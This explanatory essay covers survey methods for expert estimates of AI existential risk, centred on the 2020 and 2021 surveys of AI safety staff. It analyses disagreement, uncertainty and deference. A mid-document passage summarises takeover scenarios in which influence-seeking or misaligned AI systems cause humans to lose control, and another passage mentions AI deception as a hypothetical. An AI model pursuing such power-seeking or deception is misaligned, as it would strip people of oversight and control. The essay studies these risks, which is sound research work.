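# Measuring disagreement, uncertainty and optimism in expert and staff estimates of AI risk

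## What a survey of AI risk can measure: level, disagreement, uncertainty and optimism

In a survey of AI risk, researchers ask people who study or build artificial intelligence, or who have a record of accurate forecasting, to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. People in the field call this estimate a p(doom), a nickname that seems to date from a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong and that newspapers picked up in 2023. A large survey can collect thousands of answers, but most readers see only one figure, usually the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size.

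The outcome being estimated is normally an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second category includes futures in which people survive but never recover, for instance because AI systems hold all the power and nobody can take it back. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Survey designers word the outcome differently, so two headline figures may refer to different events.

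### From near zero to 99.99%

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned about extinction, and reporters went back to the probabilities that well-known people had given over the years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists an estimate of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Elon Musk's estimate is around 20%, that of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei is 10% to 25%, and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, is 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says any estimate would be a wild guess but thinks extinction is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also begins by contrasting Yampolskiy, at 99%, with LeCun, at effectively zero, and finds two clusters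 of belief among 111 AI experts.

The median of those five estimates is between 10% and 20%, depending on where in their ranges Hinton and Amodei really stand. It would be the same if LeCun moved up to 10% and Yampolskiy came down to 25%, even though the five would then more or less agree. Statisticians like medians because one extreme answer can't move them far, but this also means that a reader who has only the median can't tell how much the respondents disagree.

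Published figures differ partly because people are answering different questions. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's 25%, in the same article, is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction and has no deadline. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote in 2023 that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Either figure could be called his p(doom). Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that readers should compare the figures with caution because their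 conditions, time horizons and definitions vary.

A survey can remove this source of spread by asking everyone the same question, but that does not show how firmly anyone holds their answer. Hinton told CNN that people who produce such numbers, presumably including himself, are making a wild guess from gut feeling, and Axios remarks that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A questionnaire would record the same 10% for a researcher who meant it that way and for one who reached the figure after years of work and was unwilling to change it.

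### Five measures and a question for each

Five different things are at stake here, and each needs its own question or its own calculation.

| Measure | Meaning | A question that would elicit it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The centre of a set of estimates, given as a mean or a median | "How likely is it that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100?" The analyst takes the middle of the answers. |
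| Disagreement | How far the best estimates of different respondents lie from one another | The same question, in the same words, to everyone. The analyst looks at the distances between the answers. |
| Individual uncertainty | How unsure one respondent is | "Name a year by which human-level AI is 10% likely to exist, and a year by which it is 90% likely." |
| Optimism | How good a respondent expects the outcome to be overall | "Taking all outcomes together, how good or bad will AI be for humanity, from −2 to +2?" |
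| Predicted opinion | What a respondent thinks other people's estimates are | "What will the median answer of the other respondents be?" |

A common measure of disagreement is the *interquartile range*, the interval that holds the middle half of the answers. In percentage points, this range can be narrow for a group of sceptics even when their estimates differ tenfold, as 0.1% and 1% do. Some analysts therefore use *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p), on which 0.1% and 1% are about as far apart as 1% and 9%.

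A researcher can compute individual uncertainty from the width of the distribution a respondent supplies, as with the two years in the table, or can ask, "How sure are you, from 1 to 7?" The self-reported version is called *perceived uncertainty*. It is easy to collect but harder to interpret than the width, because people who are equally sure may choose different numbers.

A low p(doom) doesn't necessarily indicate optimism, because respondents with the same p(doom) can expect very different futures. For example, two respondents might both give 10% to an extremely bad outcome, but one puts the remaining 90% on an extremely good outcome, while the other puts 60% on a bad but not catastrophic outcome and 30% on no great change either way. If outcomes are scored from −2 for extremely bad to +2 for extremely good, the first respondent's expected score is +1.6 and the second's is −0.8. A survey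 that asked only about catastrophe would have recorded the same answer for both. The scores depend on a value judgement, since this scale makes extinction only twice as bad as a merely bad future, and many respondents would reject that.

Predicted opinion matters because people know roughly what their colleagues say, and this can influence their own answers. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person recalled taking a 2020 survey of AI alignment and strategy researchers. The commenter gave 65% to things they guessed many reputable people in the community would put at 10%, and submitted that answer despite worrying that it would make the community look weird. Someone more worried about this might have written 30%, and the survey would then have shown less disagreement than existed. In 2024, Hinton gave above 50% as his independent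 impression, and 10% to 20% once he took other people's views into account. A "best estimate" could mean either kind of figure, and survey answers will be closer together if people defer to one another than if they give their independent impressions.

### Arrival years: what makes a forecast wide

Economists distinguished disagreement from uncertainty decades ago, because their surveys contained data on both. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, a reprint of their 1987 article, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992) use "consensus" for how closely forecasters' best guesses cluster, and "uncertainty" for the breadth of each forecaster's own probability distribution. Forecasters can agree or disagree, and in either case they can be confident or unsure. Zarnowitz and Lambros also explain why best guesses might cluster even when nobody knows much. Forecasters read the same public data,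 use the same techniques, talk to one another, and may not want to stray far from the prevailing view. Using the spread of best guesses as a proxy for uncertainty therefore requires an assumption, which Zarnowitz and Lambros treat as an empirical question.

For a quantity such as the year in which human-level AI arrives, the two components add up exactly. Let each respondent supply a whole distribution over years, and combine the distributions into one *pooled estimate* by plain averaging, with equal weights (statisticians call this the linear pool; other ways of combining exist). Then:

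**pooled variance = average individual variance + variance of the individual means**

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. A respondent with mean *m* and variance *v* expects the squared distance between the true year and the pooled mean *M* to be *v* + (*m* − *M*)², which is her own uncertainty plus the squared gap between her mean and the group's. Averaging this over all respondents gives the two terms on the right of the identity. Knüppel and Krüger's *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* (2021) states the formula for any set of weights and traces the equal-weight version back to work from 1988.

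Two imaginary panels of four people show what the formula separates. In panel A, everyone gives a mean estimate of 2040 with a standard deviation of 13 years. In panel B, two people give 2028 and two give 2052, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Both panels have a pooled mean of 2040. Panel A's pooled variance is 13² = 169, all of it from individual uncertainty. In panel B, the individual variances average 5² = 25, and disagreement adds 12² = 144 because each person's mean is 12 years from 2040. The total is 25 + 144 = 169, so panel B's pooled standard deviation is also 13 years. The pooled mean and standard deviation are therefore not enough to tell the two panels apart.

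The two panels would be poor substitutes for each other in practice. If the individual distributions are bell-shaped, panel A gives about a 30% chance to the ten years around 2040, while panel B gives them about 8%, because hardly anyone in panel B expects arrival around then. For arrival before 2030, panel A gives about 22% and panel B about 33%. An organiser who wanted to narrow the forecast would also treat the panels differently. In panel B, the obvious step is to have the four members talk and find out what the 2028 pair know, or think they know, that the 2052 pair do not. Panel A's members already agree, so only new evidence will help.

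Knüppel and Krüger show that a pooled width, such as the 13 years here, can be too large. They start from a second identity, which concerns errors. The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the disagreement, because averaging cancels some mistakes. The linear pool, however, adds the disagreement to the individuals' average variance. If the individuals' own widths are right on average, the pool's variance therefore overstates the expected squared error of the averaged forecast by twice the expected disagreement. Knüppel and Krüger propose leaving the disagreement term out.

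That advice would be bad for panel B. By the error identity, the four will have an average squared error of at least 144 whatever year human-level AI arrives, nearly six times the 25 that their stated widths imply. At least two of them will be badly wrong, and the extra width in the pool makes up for some of their overconfidence. Knüppel and Krüger also allow for this case, noting that the added variance can be desirable when individual variances are too small. Readers can't judge from the total alone whether to trust it, so a survey report has to show both parts.

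The width of a person's distribution can also depend on where it is centred. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) studies inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and finds that individual distributions widen as the central forecast rises above the bank's 2% target, but not as it falls below. Distance from the target accounts for about 70% of the variation over time in average individual variance. Something similar seems likely for AI, though the inflation data cannot establish it. A person who expects human-level AI in 2090 has decades of room for error on the early side, while a person who expects it in 2028 has very little. If the first person gives a wider distribution, it may reflect the later date more than greater humility.

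### Yes-or-no events

The arithmetic is less helpful for a yes-or-no outcome such as catastrophe by 2100. If we code the outcome as 1 if catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not, its variance for someone who gives it probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance for the pool is the same expression with the average probability in place of *p*.

Suppose everyone on a panel says 20%. The pooled probability is 20% and the pooled variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose instead that half the panel says 0% and half says 40%. The pooled probability is again 20%, so the pooled variance is again 0.16. Go to the extreme, with four-fifths of the panel certain of survival and one-fifth certain of doom, and it is still 0.16. The variance identity holds in every case, but only the split changes:

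| Panel | Average individual variance | Disagreement | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Half at 0%, half at 40% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Four-fifths at 0%, one-fifth at 100% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

When a survey asks about arrival years, readers can at least see that the pooled distribution is wide, and in panel B they might notice its two humps. A pooled probability for a yes-or-no event is a single number with no width or shape, so readers can find the disagreement only in the individual answers or in a summary that keeps their spread.

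A single probability doesn't show how firmly a respondent holds it. If she gives a 20% chance that an event will happen, the variance is 0.16 whether she has studied the question for ten years or just guessed. When forecasting an arrival year, by contrast, she can give a range as well as a central estimate. The column headed "average individual variance" therefore doesn't measure how firmly respondents hold their probabilities, and a researcher who wants to know that has to ask them for more than a probability.

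### What an interval around a probability can mean

A natural way to measure a respondent's uncertainty is to ask for an interval, such as "20%, but anywhere from 5% to 40%". An old objection is that a probability already expresses uncertainty. On this view, someone who says 20% has fully described how unsure she is whether the event will occur, and it is unclear what being unsure about the 20% would mean.

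The computer scientist Judea Pearl points out in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) that no observation can confirm a probability for a single event, because the event either happens or does not. Suppose a notoriously crooked gambler has minted a coin in his basement. A person who does not know which way it is loaded, if forced to bet on the next toss, has to bet as though it were fair, just as she would with a coin from her own pocket. Her bet therefore cannot reveal that she trusts the 50% estimate for her own coin and distrusts it for the gambler's. Henry Kyburg makes the point formally in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), where he shows that one can always replace a probability distribution over probabilities with an ordinary joint distribution and get the single probability by averaging.

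Still, almost everyone feels that the two coins differ, and Pearl explains the feeling without adding a new kind of probability. Being unsure of a probability means being aware of reasonably likely contingencies that would change it substantially. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the gambler's coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. The average probability of heads is 50%, with a variance of 0.002, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. For the pocket coin, the standard deviation is close to zero because the loaded cases are so unlikely. Both figures follow from the person's ordinary beliefs about coins and gamblers. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) applies the same idea to weather, where a 30% chance of rain is shaky because seeing clouds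 or a clear sky would change it dramatically.

The same reply works for AI risk. Suppose two respondents, Ana and Ben, both say 20%. Ana has thought about it for years and expects nothing she could learn by 2030 to change her estimate. Ben thinks the risk depends on whether developers find a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems by then. He gives that even odds, and would go to 0% if they succeed and 40% if they fail. His possible revisions have to average out to 20%, since otherwise he should change his answer today. Ana and Ben would accept the same terms for a bet on the catastrophe itself, but not for a bet on what each will say in 2030, because Ana expects to still say 20% and Ben expects to say either 0% or 40%. The total variance for Ben is 0.16, of which learning whether developers succeeded will remove 0.04 on average and leave 0.12. This is the same calculation as for the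 half-and-half panel, applied to one person's beliefs.

This difference can affect decisions, as in a medical case that Pearl borrows from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A new patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of stomach cancer because 10% of the patients there have it. A doctor might reasonably put off an invasive examination until she has asked the patient some questions. If the estimate is still 10% afterwards, she might reasonably go ahead, because no further question would change it much. A government official with Ben's beliefs has a similar reason to pay for research on detecting deception before making an expensive decision, but one with Ana's beliefs has no such reason to wait.

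However, an interval of expected revision is only as clear as the evidence it assumes. Pearl relays a warning from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that a clever choice of contingencies can produce an interval of any width. If the contingencies include news that settles the matter, every respondent's probability could move to either 0 or 1, so everyone looks totally unsure. The interval also shouldn't narrow just because the evidence is unavailable. If a patient refuses to answer questions, the doctor's 10% will not move, but she has no reason to be more confident in it. A survey question would have to name the evidence, for example "after another forty hours of study" or "after you learn how the next five years of AI research turn out". It would also have to exclude odd reasons for revision. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum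 about the "resilience" of forecasts, tells forecasters to ignore the small chance that a brain injury will ruin their judgement and push their estimate to 90%.

Some respondents build their probability from a model, and their interval may express doubt about the model's inputs. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he got to around 20% from several inputs, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. If his answer scales with that input, changing it to 30% would give 12%, and changing it to 70% would give 28%. An interval of 12% to 28% would then describe his doubt about the input. Such an interval overlaps with how much a respondent expects to revise the estimate when research could determine the input more precisely, but it is a poor guide to revision when nothing will.

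Others decline to give a precise number. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, put his p(doom) at 10% to 90% in 2023. A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had given the same range for the risk of an AI takeover if transformative AI arrives very soon. He explained that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to go below 10% or above 90%. His range covers the answers he considers defensible, for himself or anyone else, and he need not favour any point within it. An analyst who uses the midpoint of either range will record 50%, a figure that neither man gave.

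## Two surveys of staff at AI safety organisations, 2020 and 2021

In August 2020 and May 2021, researchers surveyed people who worked on AI risk. The two surveys went to some of the same organisations and asked about roughly the same outcome. The median answer was 10% in the first and, depending on the question, 20% or 30% in the second. The answers predate ChatGPT, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which had more respondents in 2021 than any other named employer, closed in 2024. But the organiser of the 2021 survey published every answer with the names removed, so anyone can check which explanations of the gap between the medians fit the data. The organisers of the 2020 survey asked respondents how confident they were as well as what they thought.

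### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger ran the 2021 survey after a disagreement over *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI, thought this was far too low. He repeated a claim he had first made in 2017, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by unsolved technical safety problems. Carlsmith replied that this was in some tension with his own evidence about researchers outside MIRI, and another commenter offered Bensinger a bet.

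He sent the survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, including some who had recently left OpenAI. *Existential risk from AI survey results* gives its two questions in full. Both asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", the first because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and the second because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

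According to a note on question 1, respondents should compare our future with that of a similar world that makes a huge effort on technical safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 subjective years before anyone builds human-level AI. Someone who thinks that even this effort might fail, or that AI developers would ignore its results, should therefore give a lower answer to question 1 than to question 2. One MIRI respondent gave 26% and 66% respectively, for reasons of this kind.

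Forty-four people answered, or about 38%. The means were about 30% and 40%, and the medians 20% and 30%. The answers varied a lot by employer:

| Employer named | Respondents | Mean, question 1 | Mean, question 2 | Range, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 66–98% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 6–50% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% | 10–56% |
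| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 2–30% |
| None named | 16 | 33% | 45% | 3–95% |

No respondent named DeepMind as their employer. The 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI averaged 27.8% on question 2, against 80% for the five from MIRI, and the highest answer among the 22 was below the lowest of the five. The difference between MIRI and the other employers accounts for 57% of the variance among these 27 answers. Still, the respondents don't divide neatly into two groups, because the 16 people who named no employer gave answers spread fairly evenly from 3% to 95%, and the highest of the six answers from OpenAI was 15 times the lowest. Across all respondents, the middle half of the answers to question 2 runs from 15% to about 62%, an interquartile range larger than the median.

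Bensinger did not ask respondents how sure they were, but some told him. Only one put their uncertainty into numbers, giving intervals of 10% to 50% on question 1 and 10% to 90% on question 2. This person explained that their probabilities were very unstable but in practice seemed to stay within those ranges. Bensinger left this respondent off the chart, and the published means match the other 43 answers, so the intervals did not affect the headline result.

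Many others described their uncertainty in the comment box. A CHAI respondent gave 68% and 63%, and said that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Another CHAI respondent had spent about three minutes on the question. An OpenAI respondent who gave 10% and 30% had thought about the question for years, with no significant change in the last two. The chart shows each of these people as a single dot of the same size. Carlsmith's 5% estimate was no firmer than most of theirs. He wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that high and low inputs to his argument gave anything from 0.1% to 40%.

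### Five scenarios and a measure of polarisation

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett report the 2020 survey in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They sent it to 135 researchers, some independent and the rest at a dozen organisations, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy but not OpenAI or DeepMind. Seventy-five (56%) responded.

For an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, the mean answer was 23% and the median 10%. The answers were lopsided, since half the respondents gave 10% or less and the other half must therefore have averaged at least 36%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the unpublished full paper, adds that individual answers ran from 0.1% to 100%. One of its takeaways is that people in the field mostly give about 10% to unaligned AI causing human extinction. However, a median of 10% does not mean that most people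 answered about 10%. The question was also broader than extinction from unaligned AI, as it covered war, misuse and futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently short of its potential.

Clarke and his co-authors mainly wanted to know which kind of catastrophe researchers expected. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. In one, called "Superintelligence", a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more come from an essay by Paul Christiano. In the first of these, training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and once they are capable enough, they fail catastrophically and humans lose all control. In the second, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently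 lose some of their influence. The last two scenarios are deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. A sixth option covered everything else.

The medians for the five scenarios were nearly equal, between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other". Most respondents had definite views, but the medians were close because they favoured different scenarios. Almost two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. A reader who saw only the medians would probably conclude that researchers had no idea which scenario was most likely.

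To measure this, Clarke and colleagues used the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the answers from their mean. It lay between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario, and was 13 for "Superintelligence". They give a benchmark to make sense of this. Suppose the respondents split evenly into six camps, each certain of one option. The mean for any option is then one-sixth, or 16.7%. One-sixth of the respondents are 83.3 points away from it and five-sixths are 16.7 points away, so the mean absolute deviation is

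**(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points.**

The observed disagreement was therefore between a third and two-thirds of what complete polarisation would produce. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any probability question. If the mean answer is *m*, the mean absolute deviation is largest when everyone answers 0% or 100%, and it then equals 2*m*(1 − *m*). On Bensinger's question 2 the deviation was 25 points and the ceiling is 48, so that panel was also about halfway to complete polarisation. The two surveys are only loosely comparable, because Bensinger's respondents disagreed about whether a catastrophe would happen, and Clarke's about what would have caused it.

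Some of the disagreement over scenarios was related to people's jobs. According to Astral Codex Ten, policy staff were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical staff were somewhat more worried about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly 10% versus 15%, which is small compared with the variation between individuals.

### What a confidence rating can tell

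The 2020 respondents also rated their confidence in their scenario estimates from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 ("completely certain, like probability estimates for a fair dice"). The median rating was 2.

The upper label is good. Further study won't change the one-in-six chance that a die shows a four, so a high rating means that the estimate is stable, like the 50% for the coin from one's own pocket. The lower label is less useful because hardly anyone who takes a survey seriously will admit to answering at random, so in practice the scale probably starts at 1.

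The median of 2 means that most respondents put themselves closer to guessing than to the die. They weren't newcomers to the subject, since the instructions asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. People who rate themselves at 2 should be easier to persuade than people who rate themselves at 5, so disagreement among them calls for a different response.

The rating does not measure how wide anyone's uncertainty was. Two people who both give a scenario 20% with a confidence of 2 might have different ranges in mind, one from 15% to 25% and the other from 2% to 70%. Because the rating has no units, we can't put it into the variance identity alongside the disagreement or work out which is larger. We can check whether a range for an arrival year contained the true year, but no outcome could show that a confidence of 2 should have been a 4.

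A single median also doesn't show how people's confidence ratings related to their estimates. If the people who gave 70% to one scenario were also the most confident, some people in the field held firm and incompatible convictions. If they were the least confident, their answers may have been mostly noise. Clarke and his co-authors give only the overall median in their short public summary, and it is consistent with either possibility.

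They conclude that it would be valuable to study the scenarios in more detail, but also mention that people may still disagree after several attempts to clarify the issues because progress is hard. We can't tell which is right from the confidence ratings, because a researcher who expects another month of reading to change her mind and one who thinks no amount of reading will help could both choose 2. To distinguish them, a survey would have to ask whether they expect to revise their estimates, the kind of question that separates Ana from Ben.

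### Why the later answers were higher

The gap between the two surveys is larger than their medians suggest, because the 2020 survey had the lower median, 10% against 30%, for the broader event. Bensinger's question 2 covered only AI systems that fail to do what their deployers intended. The 2020 question also covered misuse, war and other failures, so the event it described can't be less likely than the one in Bensinger's question. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the organisers of the 2020 survey confirmed that they had meant to include even a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if one had been built in time, but they conceded that respondents may not have read the question that way.

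The difference between the surveys is starker when the scenario answers are included. The median respondent in 2020 put 50% on the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would put about 5% on a catastrophe of that type, plus any part of "other" that belongs there. The comparable median nine months later was 30%.

Wording could explain some of the difference between the surveys. One of the 2020 organisers suggested that Bensinger's phrase, "drastically less than it could have been", sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though the surveys' authors meant nearly the same thing by the two phrases. The organiser also suggested that some respondents may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. One of Bensinger's respondents complained that his phrase also covered a future far better than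 the present that could have been better still, and answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between the readings. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of all reachable galaxies as an existential catastrophe, while others in the discussion thought the term implied that most of the future's value was gone. On his reading, a respondent could be optimistic about life in the future and still give a high probability.

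A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether some of the highest answers came from people who had misread the questions as conditional and estimated how bad things would be *if* AI systems turned out misaligned. Another doubted this, and knew at least one person working on long-term AI risk who did believe numbers that high.

The first explanation suggested for the higher estimates in 2021 was MIRI's larger share of the respondents. Of those who named an employer, 5 of 27 worked at MIRI in 2021, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. As a rough test, reweighting the individual answers to give MIRI its 2020 share lowers the 2021 mean on question 2, among people who named an employer, from 37% to 29%. That is a sizeable part of the difference in means, but the median hardly changes. Without the five MIRI respondents, the median of all remaining answers to question 2 is still 30%. Some of those who named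 no employer may also have worked at MIRI, so a harsher test is to remove all ten answers above 65%, regardless of employer. The median is then 22%, still more than twice the 2020 figure.

The 2021 survey included organisations that Clarke's team had left out, but this doesn't explain the gap either. OpenAI was the main addition, and its staff gave the lowest answers.

Whether MIRI takes part can change a study's conclusions in other ways. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) contains a good deal of criticism of MIRI but little of MIRI's side, because none of the several MIRI staff approached for interviews was available. People are also more likely to take a job in AI safety if they think the risk is high, and reweighting responses by employer can't remove this selection effect. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft pointed out that it isn't obvious which way to correct for it. If people form their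 estimates with random error, those who err upwards will tend to join the field, and an outsider should discount the field's estimates. But if some people are quicker to notice a real danger, those who join early will be the better judges.

Bensinger also said that his own opinions might have influenced the result. Respondents knew that he worked at MIRI, and some had probably followed the argument in which he said that most researchers would give more than 10%. They may have wanted to agree with him, or people who agreed with him may have been more likely to reply. MIRI staff were only slightly overrepresented, at about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. Several people answered exactly 10% on question 1, when 11% or 15% would have supported Bensinger's claim, which is some evidence that respondents were not trying to agree with him.

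Respondents to the 2020 survey had to choose their answer from a list of 33 probabilities from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. Respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey wrote their answers in a blank box. He argued that so many finely spaced options at the low end suggest to respondents that low answers are normal, and that listing the smallest numbers first might have a similar effect, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

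The list of options in the 2020 survey limited how precisely people could give high estimates. Someone who believed 98%, as one MIRI respondent did in 2021, would have had to choose between 95% and 100%, so the person who answered 100% in 2020 may not have been expressing certainty. This choice matters on the log-odds scale, where 100% is infinitely far from every other answer. It is less clear whether the list lowered the median. Its middle option was 20%, so a respondent who took the middle of the list for a typical answer would have chosen a number above the actual median of 10%. At least one person chose 0.1% in 2020, while nobody went below 1.9% on either question in 2021, when respondents filled in a blank box. The list could explain this difference, but so could a few sceptics in the 2020 survey at organisations that Bensinger did not contact.

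In the 2021 survey, the 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI had a median of 10% and a mean of 19% on question 1, and a median of 26% and a mean of 28% on question 2, which they answered moments later. The 2020 median of 10% and mean of 23% are closer to the answers to question 1. This is still puzzling, because logically the 2020 question should have produced answers at least as high as those to question 2. But the 2021 answers show that changing the stated cause can move the same group's median by as much as the whole gap between the surveys. Plausibly, the words "existential catastrophe due to AI" make people think of a few vivid scenarios, while a question about AI systems not doing what people intended brings many more failures to mind.

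Chance also affects results from samples this small. If the 43 usable answers were a random sample, a 95% interval for the median would be 10% to 25% on question 1 and 20% to 50% on question 2. So chance could explain the difference between question 1 and the 2020 survey, but it could not easily explain the difference for question 2.

The two surveys can't show how much each explanation contributes, because they differed in wording, answer format, organiser and recipients. To isolate the effect of wording, a surveyor has to randomly assign different versions of a question within one sample, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains for its much larger survey of AI researchers.

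### Guessing the answers in advance

Before releasing the results, Bensinger invited people to guess them in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*. Only a handful wrote out detailed forecasts, but they are a rare direct measurement of predicted opinion in this field. One forecaster gave a mean for each employer:

| Employer | Question 1, predicted | Question 1, actual | Question 2, predicted | Question 2, actual |
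|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| FHI | 7% | 19% | 11% | 27% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 15% | 39% | 18% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy | 6% | 16% | 8% | 35% |
| MIRI | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

All ten predictions were too low, by an average of 14 points on question 1 and 18 on question 2, but the forecaster correctly ranked MIRI highest and CHAI second. The forecaster said they had been "systematically wrong" and attributed this to their own relative optimism about the risk.

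Michael Aird, who kept a database of published risk estimates, also underestimated how worried respondents would be. He predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for question 1, but the actual figures were 30% and 20%. He correctly expected MIRI staff to be much more worried than everyone else, but his predictions for both groups were too low. Another forecaster came closer, guessing about 20% for both questions with a wide spread.

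One forecaster expected a median of 10% on question 1 and gave 20% as their own answer, which turned out to be the median. This person held the typical view but believed it was unusually pessimistic. Someone in that position may well give a lower answer in public, as might the commenter who worried about seeming weird for giving 65% in the 2020 survey. If many people do this, everyone will underestimate how high their colleagues think the risk is.

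Bensinger erred in the other direction, claiming that at least 80% of researchers at the five organisations would give more than 10%. Of the 19 technical or strategy researchers who named one of the five, 11 (58%) did. Among technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 did. He took this as a reason to doubt his original claim, though he thought the field had probably also changed since 2017.

However, the result depends heavily on excluding answers of exactly 10%, which five of the eight researchers who missed the threshold gave. If Bensinger had said "10% or more", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have qualified, and he would have been right. People like round numbers, so a count of answers above a round threshold can change a lot when the threshold moves slightly. The result also depends on the MIRI respondents, all five of whom gave more than 10%, compared with only 6 of the 14 researchers from the other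 organisations.

The forecasters had to guess who would reply as well as what their colleagues believed, so their errors don't only reflect misjudgements of those beliefs. Aird said that he had made no allowance for unusually worried or unworried people being keener to answer. The CHAI average comes from two people, who answered 15% and 63% on question 2, so a guess of 18% might have been quite accurate for CHAI as a whole. Aird's predicted median of 6% is also fairly close to the 2020 survey's 10%.

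### One's own impression and an all-things-considered view

The spread of the 2021 answers surprised one reader, who suggested that future surveys ask each person for two estimates, one made without considering other people's opinions and one made after taking them into account. The reader expected the second set of estimates to be closer together.

Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) distinguishes independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs. An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments but not on the fact that they believe something, while an all-things-considered belief can also take into account what they believe and how trustworthy they seem. Aird recommends basing decisions on all-things-considered beliefs and being willing to report independent impressions, clearly labelled as such. According to the wiki entry *Independent impression*, Gregory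 Lewis had already separated "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered" in a post about epistemic modesty from around 2017.

People report impressions to avoid an information cascade, in which they copy a view from one another until it seems to have far more independent support than it does. If ten researchers each move halfway towards what they take to be the consensus, an eleventh who sees their answers will think that ten people independently reached similar conclusions. *EA Concepts* makes the related point that discussions can become biased if people adjust their views before they speak.

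Asking for all-things-considered views rather than independent impressions can reduce the spread of estimates without changing their mean. For example, three colleagues have independent impressions of 5%, 20% and 65%, which average 30%. If all three know this average and move halfway towards it to form their all-things-considered views, their new answers are 17.5%, 25% and 47.5%. The mean is still 30%, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers falls from 60 points to 30. In general, if everyone gives weight *w* to the group's average, the standard deviation is multiplied by 1 − *w*.

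If all three instead believe the group's average is 10%, an underestimate about as large as Aird's, their answers become 7.5%, 15% and 37.5%. The distance again halves to 30 points, but the mean falls to 20%, although none of them has learned anything about AI. Deference to colleagues reduces disagreement in both cases, and it also shifts the mean if people misjudge their colleagues' views. A survey could detect this by collecting both numbers and each person's guess at the group's average. With only the all-things-considered answers, the group would appear fairly close to agreement and somewhat less worried.

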